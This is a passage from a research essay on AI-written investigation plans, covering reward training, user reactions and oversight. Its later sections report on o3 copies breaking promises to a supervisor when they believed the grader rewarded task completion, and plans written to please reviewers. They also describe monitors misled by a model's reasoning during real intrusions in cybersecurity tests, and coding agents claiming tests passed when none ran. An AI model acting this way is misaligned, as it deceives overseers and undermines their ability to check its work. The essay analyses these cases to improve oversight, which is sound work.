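| Average, including a fifth test | 33.7 | 32.8 | 35.8 | 35.9 | 38.6 |

Using both stages gave the best score on every test, as it did for two smaller models. Reversing the stages gave worse results. The trained model still scores far below GPT-5.1, which averaged 54.5 without this training.

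It is less clear whether reducing leakage helped. In a smaller experiment, training on criteria written from the question alone produced a slightly better model than training on criteria written with the answer in view, and combining the two worked best. Wang and colleagues also compared PaperGym with RubricHub Science, a training collection with 17% leakage. LLM judges chose the PaperGym-trained model's plan 58% of the time, compared with 28% for the RubricHub-trained model and 14% for the untrained one, but the two collections differ in much more than leakage.

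PaperGym's training also led to over-optimisation. After the first stage, LLM judges preferred the smallest model's plans to the untrained model's in 73.6% of comparisons. After the second stage, this fell to 68.2%, although the rubric scores had risen. The win rate for novel insight rose from 63% to 80%, but the rate for scientific soundness fell from 72% to 62%. Wang and colleagues partly attribute this to longer replies that try to match more criteria. Their reward formula, unlike Goel and colleagues', has no penalty for length.

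### Rewarding the result of the work

Rewarding a model for results should avoid plans that only look good. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's research ideas into code, runs the experiments and uses the measured result as the reward. One task was to find a better way to train a small model on mathematics problems, and the reward was the small model's accuracy. The other was to spend 25 minutes training a small language model to predict text as well as possible. An idea that failed to run received no reward.

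On the mathematics task, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds of training, still below the unmodified code's 48%, partly because failed ideas counted as zero. The best idea in each round did not improve on either task. On the text task, the model converged on two simple changes, which accounted for 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end. Its reasoning also became shorter. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated, so the reward favoured simple ideas that reliably worked.

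Si and colleagues got better results without changing the model's weights. They gave stronger models the results of earlier ideas and asked for new ideas. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. The comparison with reinforcement learning isn't entirely fair, because the reinforcement learning experiments used a weaker model. But it suggests that past results can be useful as information as well as rewards.

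Converging on simple ideas is a serious problem in research, where one excellent idea is worth more than many mediocre ones. It may matter less in everyday investigations. If a model learned to begin almost every question about falling sales by comparing two independent records, it would serve most shop owners well. But this standard check would miss some unusual causes, such as a change to the payment provider's fraud filter.

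Running the proposed experiments also takes a lot of computing power. Each round on the text task tested 128 ideas in parallel on 1,024 specialised processors. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) avoids this by having a frozen language model predict how much each proposed experiment would help, and using the prediction as the reward. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested how well models make such predictions, using more than 2,600 records of real experiments. Giving the models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. That could help more than switching models or allowing more reasoning. A predictor for shop investigations would probably need similar records, and a model trained to maximise its predictions could learn to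 exploit its mistakes.

### Using the method for everyday investigations

The same approach could work wherever people keep records of solved problems, such as repair logs or reports on website failures. A developer could write the question from the first report of the problem and the criteria from the eventual solution. Basing the criteria on real solutions seems worth the effort. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, reports that rubrics written with reference answers led to a score of 35.9 on a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them.

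Some evidence suggests that planning skills transfer between subjects. Training on medical papers raised Qwen3-30B's scores by 15% on machine learning goals and by 17.5% on the preprints, where training on preprints directly raised them by 12%. However, these were all research goals, and the same panel of LLM judges scored the plans.

The reward would need changes. None of the seven guidelines covers what each possible result would mean or when to stop, and an investigation plan needs both. The reward should also penalize steps that couldn't change the user's decision. If it deducted 0.05 for each one, a plan that satisfies eight of ten criteria but contains five such steps would earn 0.55, while a plan that satisfies seven and contains none would earn 0.7. The word limit should also be lower than 750, because few shop owners want to read that much about an 8% drop in orders.

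A bigger gap is that these models never had to decide whether to write a plan. Every training prompt from Goel and colleagues required one, so the models could not learn in this training to answer directly or decline. A model can also score worse on tests for declining to answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower than the other general-purpose models on ResearchQA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining questions when it judged that it had too little information; each of those replies scored zero.

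To teach both skills, a developer could combine a rubric for plan quality with the rewards for choosing between answering, declining and planning. The training set would then need questions that don't call for a plan. One version of the shop question, for instance, could include the payment records, which would let the model answer directly.

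## When a plan helps the user and when it gets in the way

A good plan can still be the wrong reply if the user can't do much with it. The shop's owner can log in to the payment provider's account and count payments in half an hour. A part-time assistant who asks the same question may have no login, no say over which page to use, and only ten minutes before a sale starts.

Plans help most when the stakes are high, the user can carry out the steps, and a result could change the decision. Debugging often meets all three conditions, because a developer can usually rerun a program and see within minutes whether a suspected cause was right. Medical work-ups meet them if the user is a doctor who can order tests. A patient at home can't order a scan, so a useful plan would cover which symptoms to watch for and when to get help. In research, if an experiment takes weeks, an hour spent choosing a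 better one adds little time.

In other situations, a plan is mostly an obstacle:

| Situation | Example from the shop | A better reply |
|---|---|---|
| The user wanted a fact | "What fee does our payment provider charge?" | The fee, or the page that lists it |
| The user can't carry out the steps | The assistant has no login | A provisional answer and one thing to ask the owner |
| The user must decide now | The sale starts in ten minutes | The best choice for now, preferably one that is easy to reverse |
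| The user asked an agent to do the work | The owner has given the agent access to the payment records | The result of the count |

AI companies already separate quick factual questions from those that need more research. OpenAI, for example, advises ChatGPT users to choose ordinary search for quick facts and its slower deep research tool for thorough work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using Claude to rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The comparison adjusts for the kind of task and its value, but novices may differ in other ways. It still suggests that a plan for a beginner needs smaller steps and advice on what to do when a step fails.

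### How people react to questions and hedges

No published experiment seems to have given real users investigation plans and measured their reactions. The best evidence on how users react is about clarifying questions, which also require some effort from the user before the full answer arrives.

People tolerate many questions if they can see progress. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) put a product search system online, and its users answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, though some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful. But 12% to 17% of users' answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. Investigation plans also rely on what users report, so a model that receives a surprising payment count should ask how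 the owner counted before using the number.

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half received a recommendation immediately, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement written on the screen. For example, the user needed a lock installed within a week, but the recommended one took two weeks to arrive.

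| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing each response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people happier and more willing to accept the response that followed. They did little to help people tell good responses from bad ones, since acceptance rose by about the same amount for both. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty response when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic feels settled once the assistant has asked about it. But the assistant also tailored those parts to the user's answers, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Participants also had nothing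 to lose by choosing a bad lock.

The same thing could happen with a plan. An owner who has just told the model what a lost sale costs may feel that the model understands the shop, and then miss that a step uses the wrong week. Users are even less likely to catch a false statement about the world. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a claim that contradicted the provided source.

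There is less evidence on hedged answers. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people rely less on a model's answer when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". Relying less on an answer helps if it is wrong and hurts if it is right, so the finding doesn't show whether hedging improves decisions. There seems to be no comparable experiment on whether people look elsewhere, rephrase the question or give up when a model declines to answer. This gap matters because a plan would most often replace an "I don't know".

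### Approving a plan before the work starts

According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, users can edit Deep Research's plan before it starts, and the report then usually takes five to ten minutes. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a similar step and says users can also interrupt the research to change its focus. These plans cover only the tool's own work, but they show how people handle a plan they didn't write.

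The largest experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), had discouraging results. It gave 248 people six simulated tasks, such as setting alarms and booking flights, with an assistant based on the now very old GPT-3.5. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan before it ran, and the rest could not. Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7, and increased mental demand and frustration.

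Part of that decline was inevitable because three of the six plans were already perfect, so editing could only make them worse. On the simplest flawed plan, which combined two currency trades into one step, editing raised the rate of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. The bigger problem was that people rarely noticed the flaws. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, at least 79% said they trusted each of the three flawed ones.

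Users can't catch some mistakes when they approve a plan. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but when the assistant carried it out, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting users correct the assistant as it worked raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%, whether or not they had been able to edit the plan.

People who know the subject seem to get more out of editable plans. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor in which a researcher and an AI agent share a plan, and either can take on a step. Sixteen researchers compared it with an ordinary chat assistant. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than chat on this. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly, though a study this small could easily miss a modest loss. Ratings for usefulness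 were the same. The researchers edited 28 of the 86 steps and left the rest as the agent had written them.

Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. In the lab, they had given most steps to the agent, partly because time was short. In their own work, they kept more steps for themselves, especially deep reading, experiments and decisions about the project's direction. They also changed plans after seeing early results. This is encouraging for investigation plans because it shows people will do some of the work if they care about the question and have the skills. But these seven volunteered to continue because they liked the system, so they are not typical users.

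A plan can also be too long to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent with editable plans and a detailed log. Participants found the display wordy and repetitive, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts at the set tasks produced a wrong result. On one task, calculating a family's savings from annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts were wrong. A redesigned display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate and were more confident in their judgments when they missed an error.

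In interviews for *InterDeepResearch* (2026), every participant wanted to steer a research agent while it ran. Without that option, they had to wait for the full report, send a correction and wait for another report. An investigation plan has natural places to stop and change direction, because each step ends with a result and a choice.

### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in real work, the coding agent Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asks questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks and people interrupt it in 7.1%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

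Claude's reasons for stopping overlap with the parts of an investigation plan. In Anthropic's sample, 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 12% were to request passwords or other access. Another 21% were to get diagnostic information or test results from the user, which is close to giving the user an investigation step. Of people's interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude classified all of these reasons itself, so the percentages are rough.

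New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, but experienced users were also twice as likely to let it act without approving each step. They seem to prefer to step in when something goes wrong rather than check everything in advance, so they may find a compulsory plan more irritating than beginners would.

Independent data on how often agents ask are less flattering. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of turns.

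Baumann and colleagues note that Claude asked questions much less often in their data than in Anthropic's, but they don't settle why. Their users are open-source developers who chose to share their logs, and their data run to September 2026, while Anthropic's stop early that year. Neither source shows whether the agent asked at the right moments. The 46% figure shows that users of an agent that seldom asks still do a lot of checking and correcting, but it isn't a count of missed questions, since a developer may report a bug that no question would have prevented.

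### Tests with simulated users

Simulated users are cheap and consistent, so researchers use them to test whether asking questions leads to better results. These tests can't show whether real people would put up with the questions.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a test of 211 search tasks, mostly in Chinese, containing 463 ambiguities. For example, a description might fit several people or films, or contain a factual mistake. Each task is a chain of smaller questions, so one wrong answer can make the later ones wrong too. Another language model plays the user and supplies a prepared clue if the agent asks about the ambiguity.

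The best of 11 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, completed 43.1% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 39.8%. Newer models have replaced all three. Ambiguity accounted for much of the difficulty. When the questions were clear, Gemini got 81.0% right and Doubao got 71.4%. Reminding the models that a question might be ambiguous raised the average for the ten models with usable results from 28.6% to 33.7%.

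| What the agent did at an ambiguous point | How often it got past that point |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

The figure for asking is high partly because the simulated user holds a clue chosen to resolve the ambiguity and always tells the truth. The agents also decided when to ask, so they may have asked at easier points. The more useful result is that repeated searching did no better than guessing. Tao and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps searching has often noticed several candidates but fails to ask the user. Qwen3.6-Max was an extreme case. It asked roughly one question for every 14 tasks, but almost 95% of its questions were good.

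Asking questions before starting work can also help more than asking them along the way. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents question a client about incomplete requirements, compared asking all questions before coding to asking them throughout. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and seven succeeded only when the agent could keep asking. With the other model, the counts were 29 and three. One possible reason is that late answers kept changing the agent's earlier decisions.

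This seems to conflict with the preference of the researchers who liked revising Cocoa's plans halfway through. The results probably differ because some users know what they want at the start and others don't. In a test, the client can have a fixed list of requirements, but real developers rarely set out the whole task at the beginning, according to an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions cited in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). For an investigation plan, it makes sense to ask at the start for anything the user already knows, and to expect the rest of the plan to change as results come in.

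### Who ends up doing the work

People use an assistant to save effort, and a plan can give them more to do than they had before. The model writes the full plan for the shop in seconds, but carrying it out could take the owner an hour and a half and cost £1,000 for an analyst. Plans also favour people who already have time, access and expertise, as the figures on novices suggest. A company could save money by having its model give users plans for work it could have done itself with more computing time.

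Part of the answer is that the model should do whatever it can do itself within its permissions. For the rest, it can give a provisional answer and one cheap next step:

> I'd keep the new page for now. There's about a 30% chance it's losing sales. The quickest check is to compare completed payments with tracked orders for both weeks, which takes about half an hour. If payments fell too, we can look at failed payments next. Finding the cause could take another week and £1,000.

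The owner can read this in about 15 seconds and ignore everything after the second sentence. A 450-word plan takes nearly two minutes. Over 100 questions, reading alone would take roughly 25 minutes in the first case and three hours in the second.

The short reply also carries a risk that the owner will spend a week on the problem without having agreed to, because each answer may lead to one more small step. That is why its last sentence mentions how long the whole investigation might take.

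### Where to put the plan

The shop owner could receive the same information in three formats:

| Format | What the owner sees first | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, plan below | "Keep the page for now", with the 30% and then the steps | The decision matters and the owner can act on the steps | A long reply, of which the owner reads only the first line |
| Plan on request | The same answer and an offer to explain how to check it | The owner is busy, or the stakes are low | The owner never learns that a half-hour check exists |
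| Plan only | The steps, with no view on the page | The owner asked for a plan, or a guess could bias the people doing the checks | The owner has nothing to go on if the decision can't wait |

No study seems to compare these formats directly. The nearest result comes from *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), in which three people judged each of 100 ambiguous questions. Most of the three preferred to answer a clarifying question first in 59 cases, and to see the answers to every possible meaning at once in 33. Those who preferred the clarifying question often said it was concise and easy to use. This suggests people don't want every possibility spelled out immediately, but the judges weren't asking about their own problems, and choosing between meanings takes much less effort than checking payment records.

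Existing products show ways to make a plan optional. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that people using web search can skip a clarifying question and go straight to the results. Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes plan review as a separate option, called "collaborative planning", for developers who use the company's research agent. A chatbot could similarly show the answer and the first step, and put the rest of the plan behind a button.

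That is probably the best default for now. It gives a user in a hurry something to act on, and it lets the owner see that there is an easy check without having to ask. The model should show the whole plan immediately if the first step makes little sense without the later ones, or if acting on the provisional answer would be hard to undo.

Researchers could test this by giving people with real problems one of the three formats at random, then recording what they decided, how long they spent and which steps they carried out. If 60% of users reached the right decision with the best format and 46% with the worst, about 200 people per format would usually be enough to detect the difference. Satisfaction alone would be a poor measure, because participants in Zheng and colleagues' study were more satisfied with the assistant that asked questions, even though they accepted more of its mistakes.

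## What plans give the people who oversee AI systems

An overseer is a person or team responsible for checking what an AI system says or does. Overseers often can't tell within weeks whether a plan worked, as a shop owner usually can. If a model reports that another model is safe to release, the overseer may have no direct way to check, and may learn that the report was wrong only after the release.

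An investigation plan helps because it identifies what the model doesn't know and describes evidence that people can collect without relying on the model. The overseer also sees the plan before anyone has spent money or acted, and so can still object. A plan adds little when the overseer can easily check the answer, as with a count of payments.

### Did new training make a model less honest?

Suppose an AI company gives a coding model another round of reinforcement learning. The new version reports success more often than the old one, and the safety team asks a second model whether the training made it less honest. The second model could reply, "No, the new version is just better at coding." That may be true, but the team would have to take it on trust. A plan might say:

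> I can't tell yet whether the new version is less honest. It claims success more often, but it may also be finishing more tasks. I think there's a 40% chance that it is less honest, and I'd hold the release for now.
>
> 1. I'd give both versions the same 200 impossible coding tasks and count how often each claims success (one day, £300). I expect the old version to do so about 10% of the time. If the new version's rate is at least 10 percentage points higher, I'd hold the release and stop testing. Otherwise, I'd go on to step 2, because the new version may be honest only when it expects a reward for honesty.
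> 2. I'd train one copy of each version to expect rewards for honesty and another to expect rewards for finished tasks, then repeat step 1 with the copies (one week, £5,000, needs your approval). If the gap between the two copies' rates is at least 20 percentage points wider for the new version, I'd hold the release. If not, I'd release it. I'd stop testing either way.

Nobody can finish these tasks, so every claim of success is false, and greater skill can't explain an increase in such claims. People can confirm the count by reading the reports. With 200 tasks per version, the team would detect a rise from 10% to 20% about four times in five but could easily miss a smaller one. Before the work starts, the team can ask for more tasks or object that the plan covers only coding, when many users ask the model for medical advice.

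The second step resembles an experiment by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3, now an old model, from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader that scores the model's work rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other set reversed those preferences. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise:

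| What the copy had learned about the grader | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

A team that saw only the bottom row would conclude that training had made o3 more honest, while the top row suggests the opposite. The exact figures are partly due to the documents, which seem to have made the early version more honest whichever set it read. But in a second test, which involved falsifying records, the late version's behavior also depended more on its beliefs about the grader.

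### Plans written to please a reviewer

The experiment also suggests a problem with rewarding plans. Højmark and colleagues taught other copies that the grader and a second authority, such as users, preferred different coding styles. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions of o3 favored the grader's preferred style more strongly. When neither authority was the grader, the models' preference between the two changed comparatively little across versions.

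Højmark and colleagues did not test plans, and models with safety training may behave differently. But if a reviewer's approval earns a reward, a model could learn to write what the reviewer likes. It might add unnecessary steps to please a reviewer who values thoroughness, or choose tests that the new version will probably pass if the reviewer prefers good news. The fault would be hard to see, because a plan written to please looks the same as one written to find the truth whenever the reviewer judges well. LLM judges often disagree with experts about plans, so a plan that pleases an LLM judge could easily be a poor way to find the truth.

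Even an honest plan can be as hard to judge as an answer. *Plan-Then-Execute* suggests that a plausible plan can mislead users into trusting an agent that is wrong. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) point out that a list of steps doesn't show which ones rest on guesses. One software practitioner they interviewed received a plan that a network restriction made impossible. The restriction was documented only deep in another team's wiki, so nothing in the plan would have revealed the problem.

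The honesty plan could contain a similar mistake. If a strong model can finish some of the "impossible" tasks, the test will count true reports as lies. The safety team might miss this when reading the plan, but it could find out by running the code from a few of the reports counted as lies. The team would have nothing similar to check if the model had only answered "no."

### How carefully people review requests

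The best evidence on approval habits comes from coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject only 3% of requests to carry out a single action, but 39% of plans. This suggests that people take plans more seriously, though a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one just to change a feature. The figures don't show whether the plans people reject are the bad ones.

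Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one ordinary permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Automatic screening blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to support making the screening its default. Still, the drop in refusals over a session is a bad sign for any system that asks people to approve requests all day.

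People hurry through reviews of plans too. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes later. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans before execution as an oversight measure, but reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

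An overseer with limited time should therefore review fewer plans. Suppose agents submit 60 plans a day, five of them have serious faults, and the overseer has two hours. Skimming all 60 at two minutes each catches, say, 10% of the faulty plans, or one every two days. A careful review takes ten minutes and catches half of the faulty plans it covers, but the overseer has time for only 12 reviews. If the 12 plans with the highest stakes include four of the faulty ones, careful review catches two a day. The overseer still needs a reliable way to pick those 12, and shouldn't leave the choice to the model that wrote them.

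The way a request presents the evidence matters as well. In Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers decided whether to approve an agent's actions. In one case, a user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file it wanted to send contained full invoice records. The recipient and file name looked fine, so the problem was visible only to someone who knew the restriction and where the data came from. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

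| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

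More information seems to have helped, although reviewers took longer and rejected slightly more safe requests. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is less certain, because with only 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The equivalent for the honesty plan would be a first line such as "If you approve this and neither step finds a problem, the new version goes to all users." The plan's assumptions should also be easy to see. Felder and colleagues built a tool that lets developers inspect and challenge a plan's assumptions before approving it. The 16 developers who tried it reported more control than with ordinary planning tools, but their reviews took longer. The extra time is easier to justify for a model release than for a small code change.

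### Whether agents stop in time

A chance to object is useful only if the agent stops before it acts. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change, which means the agent should decline or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero.

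The benchmark covers eight scenarios. In five, the agent can recognise the problem before starting work: a missing detail, an ambiguous action, contradictory requirements, unusually high stakes or a missing tool. In the other three, the problem appears during the work, when a tool fails, sources conflict or a new risk emerges.

Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs (59.5%), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%). Newer models have since replaced both. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but stopped correctly on only 59.1% of the tasks where they should stop. They did worst on tasks with conflicting evidence, which is a common reason to investigate. In 74% of the cases where a warning sign appeared during the work and the agent failed to stop, the agent had seen the sign. Noticing a problem often didn't change what the model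 did, as with questions that lack information.

Some agents stopped too late. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled it before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another 17.8% of the runs where agents should have stopped, they didn't take the action, but they neither said they were declining nor asked for clarification. This did no damage, but it gave the overseer nothing to act on. A plan would at least explain what was missing. *AgentAbstain* doesn't measure whether agents explain this, because they can pass by refusing without giving a reason.

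In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. The models tended to discount or misread signs that their surroundings were real. If they had paused to ask the people running the tests, the mistake would probably have come to light before anyone was harmed.

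One model spent a long time investigating whether the internet it could reach was real. Most of the evidence indicated that it was, but the model concluded that it was using a replica and stopped only when it later realised its mistake. So an investigation can fail if the investigator decides what the results mean after seeing them. A plan written beforehand could have listed the signs that the internet was real and required the model to stop if it found them.

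The models' explanations misled others too. When an automatic monitor could read one model's reasoning, in which the model insisted that nothing was real, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the monitor could see only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Anthropic had also relied on the models' stated beliefs in its first report, and later said it should have been more cautious. An overseer should therefore look at the results of an investigation before reading the model's interpretation of them.

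### Checks the author doesn't control

The model that writes a plan also chooses which evidence people collect. Suppose the new version in the honesty example is less honest on three of ten kinds of task. If the plan tests only one of the other seven, it will miss the drop in honesty. If the safety team instead picks three of the ten kinds at random, it has a 71% chance of including at least one where honesty fell. The team should choose after the model has submitted its plan, so that the model can't adapt to the choice.

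An outside investigator can be more independent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the Claude incidents. It can interview Anthropic's employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it doesn't have to rely on Anthropic's selection of evidence. An investigation like this takes months of expert time, so it makes sense only for serious questions.

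The overseer should also store the predictions where the model can't edit them. In the honesty plan, the model predicts that the old version will claim success on about 10% of the impossible tasks. If it claims success on 40%, either the tasks are faulty or the model misunderstood the old version, and the team should find out which before comparing the two versions.

Spending limits address the risk that a model might keep proposing sensible tests without ever committing to an answer. After the second step, for example, it could propose longer tasks, then other programming languages, then conversations with real users. Anthropic found a related habit in a small share of attempts during Claude Mythos 5's training, when the model argued its way around a constraint to a convenient conclusion. In nearly a fifth of those attempts, it made up an excuse to give up.

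For the honesty question, the team could allow £6,000 and two weeks, after which the model must give its best answer and a probability. To get more money or time, the model would have to show that another test could change the release decision and would be worth the cost. A fixed limit will sometimes end a useful investigation too early, but to set one, the team has to decide how much the answer is worth.

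Finally, the overseer should record whether each plan settled its question. Suppose a model writes 50 plans that cost an average of £900 each to carry out, and 20 of them settle their questions. The team can compare the resulting cost of £2,250 per settled question with another model's. The record should also include the provisional answers, so that the team can check the model's calibration.

The score shouldn't depend on the model's own account of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions. In the sessions with a clear plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps. That isn't necessarily a fault, since developers were no more likely to correct the code when an agent strayed further from its plan. The agents' reports are more worrying because they mentioned only about one action in eleven, and the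 further the work departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the work. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although the log contained no test runs.

A team that scored plans from such reports would often give credit for checks that never happened, so it should score them from the logs instead. It should also repeat a few investigations with different tests, because a model that learns to settle questions quickly may settle some wrongly.
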